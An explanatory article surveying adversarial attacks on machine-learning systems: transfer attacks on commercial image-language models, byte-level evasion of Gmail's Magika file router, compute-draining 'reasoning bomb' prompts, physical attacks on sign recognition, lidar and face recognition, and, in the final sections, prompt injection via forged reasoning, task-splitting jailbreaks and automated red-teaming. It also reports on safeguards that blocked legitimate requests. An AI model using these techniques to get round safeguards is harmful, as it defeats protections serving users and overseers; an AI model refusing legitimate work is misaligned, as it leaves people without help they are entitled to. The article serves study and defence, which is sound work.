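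### Attacks without a copy of the network

An attacker without the weights can still estimate slopes one input at a time, as ZOO does. A full set would take only 49 queries for the phishing data, which has 48 features, but at least 150,529 for the 224 × 224 photograph, so for images the attacker needs a method that doesn't examine every input.

Square Attack, the random search that worked so well against tree ensembles, is one such method. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists a success rate of 99.8% on photographs against ResNet-50, a standard image network, with an average of 401 queries. In that setting, the attacker sees the model's scores and accepts any wrong label. The task is harder when the model returns only its top label and the attacker wants a specific wrong one. According to *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label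 Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025), practical limits on commercial services often allow from a few hundred to somewhat under a few thousand queries.

Such limits help because attacks rarely succeed on the first attempt. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that this was true even of attackers who knew every component. They recommended that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

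An attacker can avoid that lockout by developing the attack on a different network, called a surrogate, and sending the target only the finished version. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that this works because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures and found that the better a design learned from them, the more often attacks built on the original network transferred to it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose instead that similar data produce similar overlaps between concepts. An attack that fools several surrogates at once is more likely to transfer, because it can't depend on the quirks of one.

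Transfer also works against large commercial models that accept images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes M-Attack-V2, which alters one picture so that open image models represent it internally as they would a second picture chosen by the attacker. The attack averages the slopes from many random crops, because shifting a crop by a few pixels can change its slopes almost completely. Without using the models' weights, it succeeded in 60% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

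Newer models may be harder targets for a given attack. The first version of M-Attack had a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar drop in small models, with the SGA attack succeeding in 69% of cases against GPT-4.1 Nano and 33% against GPT-5 Nano. But M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra by 20 percentage points, so results from an old attack are a poor guide to how safe a new model is.

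### The Gmail file router

The best-documented case in a working product involves files, which are harder to attack than photographs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments. Scanning every file with every malware detector would be too slow, so Gmail first looks for known malicious patterns and then identifies the file's type to choose a specialised scanner. Magika, a small neural network, does part of this routing. It reads 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file, and outputs a probability for each of 113 file types.

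Google had published Magika as open source, and Gmail used the same weights to route files to scanners. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on their own computer with full knowledge of the routing model. If Magika sent a PDF to a scanner for another file type, the attacker didn't have to fool the specialised PDF scanner.

Bytes were harder to attack than pixels. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 makes it slightly brighter, but the same change to a byte may turn one instruction into another. A byte also has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can't take steps small enough for the slope to predict their effect accurately. There are about 10^63 ways to change 13 of the 1,536 bytes, and many would break the file, because a PDF needs a recognisable header and other formats contain lengths or checksums that have to match.

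Nasr and colleagues dealt with this by using the slopes only as a hint. Their method, adapted from an attack on language models called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly ranks the byte positions by how strongly they affect the network's output, tries replacement values at the highest-ranked ones, and keeps the replacement that works best. They kept the file usable by changing only "blind spots", such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive, which programs ignore or tolerate. Many formats have more than 1,000 such bytes near the beginning or can make room for them.

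Changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases when the attack ignored the format rules. On seven common formats, an attack that followed the rules reached 90% with 13 changed bytes and succeeded on every file with more changes.

These percentages measure how often the router was wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. The researchers demonstrated the full attack with one malicious PDF. They chose a sample that popular antivirus products missed, altered it to fool Magika and older file-type checks, and removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that ending to the PDF scanner. The message reached a second account they controlled, and the file opened normally on Ubuntu 22. On some other systems, the recipient would have had to restore the ending first. The researchers had Gmail's permission and targeted no real users.

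Keeping the weights secret was not enough to protect the network. When the researchers retrained it from a different random start, attacks built on one substitute network succeeded only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But attacks built to fool several substitutes at once succeeded almost as often as direct attacks. An attacker could use the same method if the defender varied the network's design or secretly changed which parts of the file it reads. Training on attacked files helped only against small changes, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary files.

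The defence that worked scrambles the bytes in blocks of 16 before they reach the network, using a secret key and a single round of the AES cipher. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the network learns from, but one round preserves enough of them. If an attacker trains substitute networks with other keys, their slopes are a poor guide to the real network's. Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

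Malware authors can change more than 50 bytes, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large query-based search, a stolen key or even many random changes could still mislead the router. The repair mainly removed the advantage attackers had gained from the published copy.

### Running cost as a target

An attacker may not need a wrong answer if the right one takes too long or costs too much. Decision trees offer little opening for this. A tree of depth 6 makes at most six comparisons for any input, so an ensemble of 500 such trees makes at most 3,000. A plain image network is similar, because it normally performs the same operations for every picture of a given size. (Some specialised chips save energy by skipping zeros, and an attacker can design an input that produces few of them.)

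Other networks adjust their work to the input. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, identify several places where an attacker can exploit this:

- An early-exit network stops at an early layer when it is confident. An input that keeps it unsure makes it run through more layers.
- Many object detectors propose boxes around possible objects and then compare overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.
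- A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it generates a stop signal, so a prompt that delays the signal increases the cost.

A service's owner can limit the number or size of requests to stop a flood of ordinary ones from overloading it, but in this attack a single short, well-formed request causes the extra work. The final answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2021, in which Shumailov and colleagues used inputs they called sponge examples to raise the energy use and delay of real translation services by up to 6,000 times.

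Models that reason at length before answering have made it easier to write short prompts that are expensive to answer. The cost of a request is roughly proportional to the total tokens in the prompt, reasoning and answer, and the prompt can be a small part of that. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. As the puzzles improved, the victim would take longer to answer, so waiting for it each time would slow the training more. They therefore trained a small network that takes about 0.2 milliseconds to predict the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state.

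They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The puzzles produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions did and about 287 times the length of the prompt. In a simulated service with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the service handled roughly half as many ordinary requests. A hostile request therefore took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. This is well above the sixfold to sevenfold difference in tokens, so the result probably depends on the model and traffic in the simulation. With a flat monthly subscription, the provider pays for the extra computation.

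Gu and colleagues recommend limiting work before the computationally intensive step. A detector that reports at most 100 objects is still vulnerable if it first compares 10,000 boxes, so the limit has to apply to the boxes that enter the comparison. For a reasoning model, the equivalent is a cap on reasoning tokens, but a low cap also cuts off honest users with hard problems. The importance of a delay depends on the system around the model. An extra second may go unnoticed in a chat but may leave a car too little time to brake.

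## What changes when the input comes through a camera?

The attacks on photographs described so far mostly assume that the attacker can give the network a finished file. When the input comes through a camera, an attacker usually can't do that, but can instead interfere with the scene, the sensor, the image processing or the connection that carries the picture to the model, often without access to the computer that runs the model.

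Besides altering the sign, an attacker can shine a laser into the sensor or stick something on the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object.

Attackers can exploit software that shrinks images. If the software keeps one pixel in ten along each side, only 1% of the original pixels reach the network, and an attacker who knows which ones needs to change only those. This works better on uploaded files than on road signs, because an attacker at the roadside can't control individual pixels. An attacker may also replace the camera's feed entirely, which matters most for face recognition.

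### Patterns that survive distance, angle and light

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change the numbers in an image file from physically realisable ones, which must still work after a camera has captured them. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties such attacks face on a road. Distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches, and the light and background vary. Printers can't reproduce every colour exactly, and a change large enough to work in a file may be too faint for the camera to register.

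These obstacles defeated many early attacks, which suggested that real systems might be safe in practice. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame them by including the viewing conditions in the calculation, a method they called expectation over transformation. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) used a variant to design a printed patch that works against any background. The attacker looks for the patch *p* that solves

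*p̂ = argmax_p E[log P(y_target | A(p, x, l, t))]*

Here *x* is a background photograph, *l* a location in it, and *t* a transformation such as a rotation or change of size. *A* pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, *P* is the probability the network gives the attacker's label, and *E* is the average over random choices of *x*, *l* and *t*. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of *x*, *l* and *t*, uses backpropagation to find which colour changes in the patch would raise the average, and changes the colours slightly that way.

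Suppose one patch gets the attacker's label with probability 0.99 from straight ahead but 0.05 from each of three other angles, while a second gets 0.70 from all four. The first is the better digital attack, but its average probability is 0.285, against 0.70 for the second. Averaging log probabilities favours the second patch even more strongly, because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero.

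Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the object. Physical attackers therefore often accept a visible pattern and try to disguise it as something harmless, such as graffiti.

Athalye and colleagues also applied the method to solid objects, treating the rendering of a three-dimensional model as one more transformation. They printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make an image classifier label it "rifle", a target they had picked at random. Of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", 16 as some other wrong object and 2 as a turtle. It also labelled a baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 photographs. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier.

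### Glasses and stickers

A year earlier, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, had attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They adapted an existing face network to recognise small groups that included three of the researchers, who then wore the frames. Frames designed to prevent recognition succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonation was less predictable, with the network identifying one man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time but another as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. The researchers had full knowledge of the network in these attacks, but they also achieved impersonation against a commercial system without knowing its internals. Eykholt and colleagues noted that pose, distance and lighting had varied little in the experiments.

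Conditions on roads vary much more. Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers to make a network read a stop sign as a "Speed Limit 45" sign. They averaged over both real photographs of signs under different conditions and simulated changes, because simulation alone might miss physical effects. A mask confined the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and an extra term in the objective penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. To choose the areas, they first let the pattern cover the whole sign and looked for where the strongest changes were.

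The stickers produced the wrong label in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had built the target classifier themselves and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign with a detector. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues showed that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt's group later extended the method to the YOLO detector.

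*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The attack used printed signs that consistently misled a car's recognition system in real driving, and it required no knowledge of how that system worked.

### Do the attacks work on production cars?

One successful attack on one car doesn't show how most cars would respond. In broader tests presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, existing attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems succeeded much less often overall than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is a common design that the researchers called spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps that detection in memory as the car drives on, even if later frames don't show the sign.

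If a system keeps a sign in memory after detecting it once, an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame. Suppose the camera captures 20 frames on each approach, and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the frames are independent, the attack succeeds on only about 12% of approaches (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones show the same sticker in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. At one extreme, the attack works in every frame of an approach to the sign or in none, so a 90% success rate per frame means it succeeds on 90% of approaches. But failures may also cluster at one distance. A sticker that hides the sign in the same 18 of 20 frames on every approach also averages 90% per frame, yet it never hides the sign for a whole approach. Testers therefore need to count successes over whole approaches as well as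 in individual frames.

Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If one detection is enough and frames are independent, a false sign detected in only 10% of frames is accepted on about 88% of approaches. The system could require several detections before it accepts a sign, but it would then take longer to recognise real signs.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested this second kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design posters that look like advertisements or street art but that a sign detector classifies as a traffic sign of the attacker's choice. An attacker could put such a poster on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

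Ma and colleagues first filmed posters of 60 × 60 cm from up to 30 metres away, with a camera set up like those in the Baidu Apollo driving system. Across all conditions, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The speed-limit poster worked in at least 96.6% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The stop-sign poster worked in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. They argue that a complete system's memory would still raise the night result to 100%, but they did not test production cars at night.

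Results also depended on distance and the detector. The table gives the share of frames in which each of three detectors reported a stop sign, with the camera facing the poster on a sunny day. The researchers designed the poster using YOLO v5.

| Distance | YOLO v5 | YOLO v4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 100% |
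| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 100% |

Distance matters because a car needs time to react. An older attack, SIB, worked only from about 15 metres, even on the detector it was built for. In a driving simulator, SIB never made the car stop in ten trials, while DiffSign did every time. SIB also transferred poorly to other detectors. In digital tests, it succeeded 98.6% of the time on its own detector but averaged 17.0% across eight detectors, compared with 82.7% for DiffSign.

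Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars of different brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement. They placed posters in front of the car and to the side, and cleared the system's memory between runs. The false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This is strong evidence that an attack designed on public models can transfer to some commercial products. An experimenter watched only the display, so the test doesn't show that either car would have braked.

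The disguise was also imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might notice something odd about the posters.

### Lidar, radar and the camera's shutter

Many automated vehicles also use lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres and hit something 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds and the lidar treats it as the reflection, the lidar records an object at 15 metres. An attacker can inject many such false points to create a ghost object, or overwrite the reflections from a real object to hide it.

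Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting it. Some also use pulse fingerprinting to recognise their own light, probably by the interval between two pulses. An attacker can fire so many pulses that some match the interval by chance, but this overheats the laser. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reduced the overheating by using knowledge of the lidar's scan timing to let the laser cool between bursts. The same laser could then fire at more than 25 times the previous rate.

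Sato and colleagues also built a device that tracks a moving lidar from the roadside. The lidar could be located in ordinary camera images only up to 5 metres away, but an infrared camera detected its laser light from more than 100 metres. The device could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. An existing removal attack hid objects from the car at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at that speed. The new attack, built for fingerprinting lidars, succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. A car that could detect the objects again at 40 metres might still stop if it reacted quickly.

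Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, which failed to detect a mock car ahead and crashed into it. They ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to avoid damage and injury. The high-speed test shows that the sensor can lose an object, and the low-speed test shows that the driving software can then hit it, but no test combined the two.

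Some lidar attacks need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's beams, which added objects to its view or removed them. Other attacks target the car's estimate of its position, which it makes by comparing lidar measurements with a map. In real-world tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted this estimate by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, with each of three popular positioning methods.

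Attackers can also exploit the timing of a rolling-shutter camera, which records an image row by row instead of all at once. If a camera reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, with a very short exposure for each, a two-millisecond laser flash would colour a band of about 100 rows. An attacker can time the flashes to try to place this band across a traffic light in the image. The attacker has to keep the laser on the lens and match the camera's timing, which is harder when the car is moving.

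Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. The attacks include lasers that make a camera misread traffic lights, sound that distorts camera images, and false radio signals that add or remove objects in a radar's view. They mainly argue that a sensor error causes harm only if it survives the rest of the system. For example, if the software combines lidar and camera readings, a false lidar object matters only if the lidar reading outweighs the camera's.

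Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a ghost vehicle. A spoofer has difficulty placing one within 5 metres of a modern lidar, where it would trigger immediate braking, but can more easily place one at medium range. If the ghost appears to move steadily over many frames, the tracking software treats it as a real vehicle, and the prediction software may predict that it will enter the car's path, causing the car to brake.

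A second sensor helps least when one physical object can mislead both sensors. The review includes objects shaped and coloured to evade camera and lidar detection at the same time. It covers only cars with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, not those in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

### In front of the camera or behind it

Face recognition can be attacked in two ways that need different defences. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false face, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. The system may use a liveness check, which looks for signs of these objects or asks the person to move. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that such checks could largely stop masks and photographs downloaded from social networks. Their own attack used printed glasses, which a liveness check may not catch because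 the wearer is a living person who can blink and turn on request.

In a video-feed attack, also called an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and supplies video of a false face. When a bank's app requests live video from the phone, other software may supply a recording or a synthetic face. On a computer, a program can appear to the browser as an ordinary webcam. An attacker may also alter the app or replace the video on its way to the bank's server.

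Injecting video into the feed removes most of the physical obstacles. The attacker doesn't have to print anything or cope with changing light, and the video contains no paper edge or screen glare for a liveness check to find. The attacker can also choose every pixel, so the gradient methods for image files become useful again. Asking for a random head movement can stop an old recording, but not software that makes a synthetic face follow the attacker's movements in real time. The bank also has to check that the video came from a real camera through an app that nobody has altered. Testers need to measure resistance to masks and to injected video separately, because a high score against masks is weak evidence of resistance to injected video.

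Sometimes an attacker needs no special technique, because the system is already inaccurate under certain conditions. Face-recognition software usually gives two pictures a similarity score and treats them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger in 100,000 is wrongly accepted on average, but one in 1,000 is when both people belong to a group whose faces the network distinguishes poorly. An impostor from that group who tries 500 accounts belonging to other members would expect 0.5 false matches, compared with 0.005 at the average rate. The average would greatly understate the risk to people in that group.

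Poor light can also help an impostor indirectly. It lowers the scores of genuine customers, so the system's owner may reduce the threshold or allow more attempts to avoid locking them out. If a false face has a 2% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 10%. An impostor can choose a dark room to take advantage of the looser rules.

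The same applies to road signs. If a detector only just recognises a faded sign at dusk, a small sticker may be enough to hide it. Darkness doesn't always help the attacker, though. Ma and colleagues' stop-sign poster worked less well at night. A tester needs to measure both ordinary accuracy and attack success in each kind of light.

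## Why can ordinary text defeat a language model's rules?

Developers set a traffic-sign classifier's task during training, and when it runs it receives only images to classify. A language model receives some of its instructions when it runs, in the same text as the material it has to work on. An attacker can therefore write text that competes with those instructions.

When the email assistant's software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the emails, it puts a marker before each part to show its role, such as system, user or tool output. Then it splits everything into tokens, and the model calculates the probability of the next token from all the earlier ones. The markers are also tokens, so they affect the calculation, but nothing in it prevents words in an email from influencing the answer as strongly as words in the system prompt.

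Developers intend models to follow an order of authority, called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user, and text from tools should inform the model without commanding it. But the model learns this order from training examples and no separate program enforces it, so the model only tends to follow it. A database can avoid the similar problem of SQL injection by receiving the command and the customer's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent yet. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends role labels and warnings as good engineering practice, but doesn't treat them as a hard security boundary.

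### How a model identifies the source of a text

Users normally can't insert the real role markers, because the provider's software adds them, but they can imitate the style in which any part of the input is usually written. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated whether the marker or the style affects the model more.

The researchers put each passage of ordinary web text behind five different role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning.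 Without any markers, the figure was 83%. When the whole conversation was marked as the user's words, the figure was 85% again and the probability of "user" was only 2%, so the text's style had more effect than its marker.

A reasoning model relies on its own earlier reasoning when it writes an answer, so it may rely just as much on an attacker's text that passes for that reasoning. Ye and colleagues had another language model write false reasoning in the target's style and attached it to 313 harmful requests. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025, which had complied with at most 4% of such requests under standard attacks. With the false reasoning, the two open models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

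Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time). But when the researchers kept the argument and removed the typical style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style caused much of the effect in these models, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on models released since.

### Who attacks whom?

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on another company's language model. The assistant's system prompt contains discount codes and an instruction to keep them secret. A customer who obtains the codes by writing a message that overrides this instruction has carried out a direct prompt injection against the travel company. If the customer gets the assistant to explain how to make a weapon, whether with the same message or another, that is a jailbreak, because it defeats a rule set by the model's developer.

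The distinction helps show who can fix the problem. The travel company can't retrain the model, but it can keep the codes out of the prompt and let ordinary software decide who gets a discount. The model's developer can't do the same with knowledge already in the model's weights.

Researchers classify attacks differently here too. Vassilev and colleagues discuss direct prompting attacks separately from indirect injection, which divides attacks by the route the text takes. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a more trusted role, such as the system prompt or the model's own earlier answers.

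### Kinds of jailbreak

In 2023, Wei and colleagues classified jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit conflicts between the goals a model is trained to meet. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, be helpful and refuse certain requests. A jailbreak may present a forbidden request as part of a story, a role to play or an urgent need, so that refusing conflicts with the other goals.

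Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a case of this kind. A tester asked for a scene in a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. In another test, where the aim of reducing harm conflicted with the aim of refusing, the model refused to name a dose for injecting a drug and then gave details of how to make an injection safer.

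Other jailbreaks use forms of input that safety training didn't cover. A model learns to read from a vast range of text, but developers can only use a much smaller range of examples to train it to refuse. It may therefore understand a request written in a rare language, an unusual spelling or a code, but fail to recognise that it should refuse. Rando and colleagues also list very long inputs, random changes to the text, and strings of apparent nonsense added to a request.

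An attacker may also split a forbidden task into questions that are harmless on their own. This attack doesn't depend on confusing the model, so better recognition of harmful requests does little to stop it.

Image generators usually depend on filters. One filter may check the prompt before the generator runs, and another may check the finished picture. Each filter is a classifier that allows or blocks what it checks, so the attack is more like getting past a spam filter than persuading a chatbot. The prompt has to pass the filter and still produce the forbidden picture.

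Such prompts exist because the filter and the generator process the words differently. A word-list filter will miss a paraphrase or a foreign word that the generator interprets correctly. A filter that examines the picture may miss forbidden content in a drawing style that was rare in its training data. Each refusal also gives the attacker feedback, as the junk folder does for a spammer. Someone who runs an open image model on their own computer can remove the filters.

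### Why jailbreaks are harder to study than adversarial examples

In a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on classifiers. They point out that researchers still haven't solved even those simpler problems.

It is hard to define when an attack on a language model has succeeded. An attack on a sign reader succeeds if the output is wrong, whereas an attack on a language model succeeds if the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers at first searched the answers for certain phrases and later used another language model to judge them. People without expert knowledge also have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work. What should count as an attack is unclear too. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks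 the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but gives the user nothing new.

Companies and attackers disagree about this in practice. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic now rates the severity of a jailbreak on four scales:

- how far it takes attackers beyond what they could already do
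- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

These scales make a dispute more precise, but each still requires judgement.

The attacker's options also have no natural limit. Besides sending any text, someone who has the model's weights can retrain the model or delete parts of it. An attacker may want knowledge that survives retraining in a language model, whereas retraining an image classifier would only give them a worse classifier.

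**Searching for attacks** is harder as well. Projected gradient descent relies on small steps, but a token can't be changed slightly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token addition has 10^100 possible versions. The attacker also needs something to maximise, and no formula measures harm. Researchers have therefore maximised the probability that the answer begins with words of agreement, which doesn't guarantee that anything harmful follows.

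Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that researchers adapted to mislead Gmail's file router, came from this work. According to Rando and colleagues, such searches are extremely inefficient, close to random search, and typically produce gibberish. People often do better with role play, persuasion or long conversations. For images, however, automated attacks consistently found worse failures than people did. Developers could therefore use projected gradient descent as a standard test of image classifiers, but they have no equally trusted test for language models.

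Developers have partly closed this gap by using language models as attackers. Anthropic's automated attacker can call the target 400 times, see what the safeguards block, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Because these attackers write ordinary language, they can use the same tactics as people. In outside tests of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios, while human testers at Trajectory Labs eventually obtained four with the help of a second model. The tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that people are still better attackers.

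Automated judges make mistakes that can distort the results. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defence can look better than it is if its filter resembles the judge, because both will miss the same harmful answers.

The judge's small errors matter more when harmful answers are rarer. Suppose 1% of the answers in a test are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 3% of all answers, and about two-thirds of those will be false alarms.

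Outsiders also can't always tell which system they are testing. Companies update their models without announcing it, and a product may add filters around the model. If an attack fails when a researcher repeats it a month later, the researcher may not know whether the company improved the model, added a filter or blocked that one prompt.

### Is it easier to forbid an output everywhere?

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument. One is that the difficulties they describe are those of real security, which researchers used to avoid by studying artificial problems with small changes to images. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than defending an image classifier. A classifier has to use the label "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, so it must judge every picture correctly. A language model could refuse in every context to explain how to build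 explosives, without working out who is asking or why.

They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions. In outside tests described in Anthropic's system card, for example, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for published software flaws. The testers never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many tasks.

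They did submit 11 possible breaks. One involved finding and repairing a flaw, which is permitted. In the other ten, they split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without showing the model the target or the overall goal. When a request did state the goal, the safeguards blocked it. Six of the ten sessions led to no working exploit. In the other four, a less capable model supplied the critical steps, in three cases by assembling the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had produced.

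Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, in which case the successes added little danger. They still show the limit of a rule about outputs, because Fable 5.1 could obey the rule in each conversation while the attacker collected the parts.

Many outputs are also harmful only in some contexts. Finding a flaw in a program helps both those who want to repair it and those who want to exploit it. Fable 5.1 searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders are more likely to have the source. Anthropic also gives vetted organisations the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos. Both policies depend on context, which a single rule for all contexts was meant to avoid.

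Overly strict safeguards also block legitimate requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's, and that Anthropic considers them just as robust. If they are, many of the requests blocked earlier were legitimate. The reply is therefore strongest for the few outputs that hardly anyone needs for a good purpose, and weak for most of computer security and much of biology.

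### Are newer models harder to attack?

Another reply is that newer models resist attacks better than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they think resistance to worst-case attacks has barely improved.

Results from 2026 support the claim about averages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. 0DIN, an outside group that collects jailbreaks for generative models, reports in *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that fewer of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on each successive model it tested. Anthropic's tests with plainly harmful requests, which don't involve a jailbreak, show no such trend.

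| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59% | GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% |
| 0DIN, catalogued jailbreaks that worked | Claude Opus 4.7: 130; Opus 4.8: 91 | Claude Fable 5: 11 |
| Anthropic, harmless answers, no system prompt | Claude Fable 5: 96.94% | Claude Fable 5.1: 94.67% |
| Anthropic, harmless answers, with its app's system prompt | Claude Fable 5: 99.54% | Claude Fable 5.1: 99.53% |

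The first two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing and expects the count of 11 to rise. A catalogue of known jailbreaks also favours newer models, because developers have had time to train them against those jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that automated attackers wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly.

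OpenAI tested whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that the company had not used to generate training data. The company also used separate attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and Astra did better against these than earlier models did. This makes it unlikely that Astra had just learned to recognise old prompts. All these tests target the model without the extra classifiers that protect the product.

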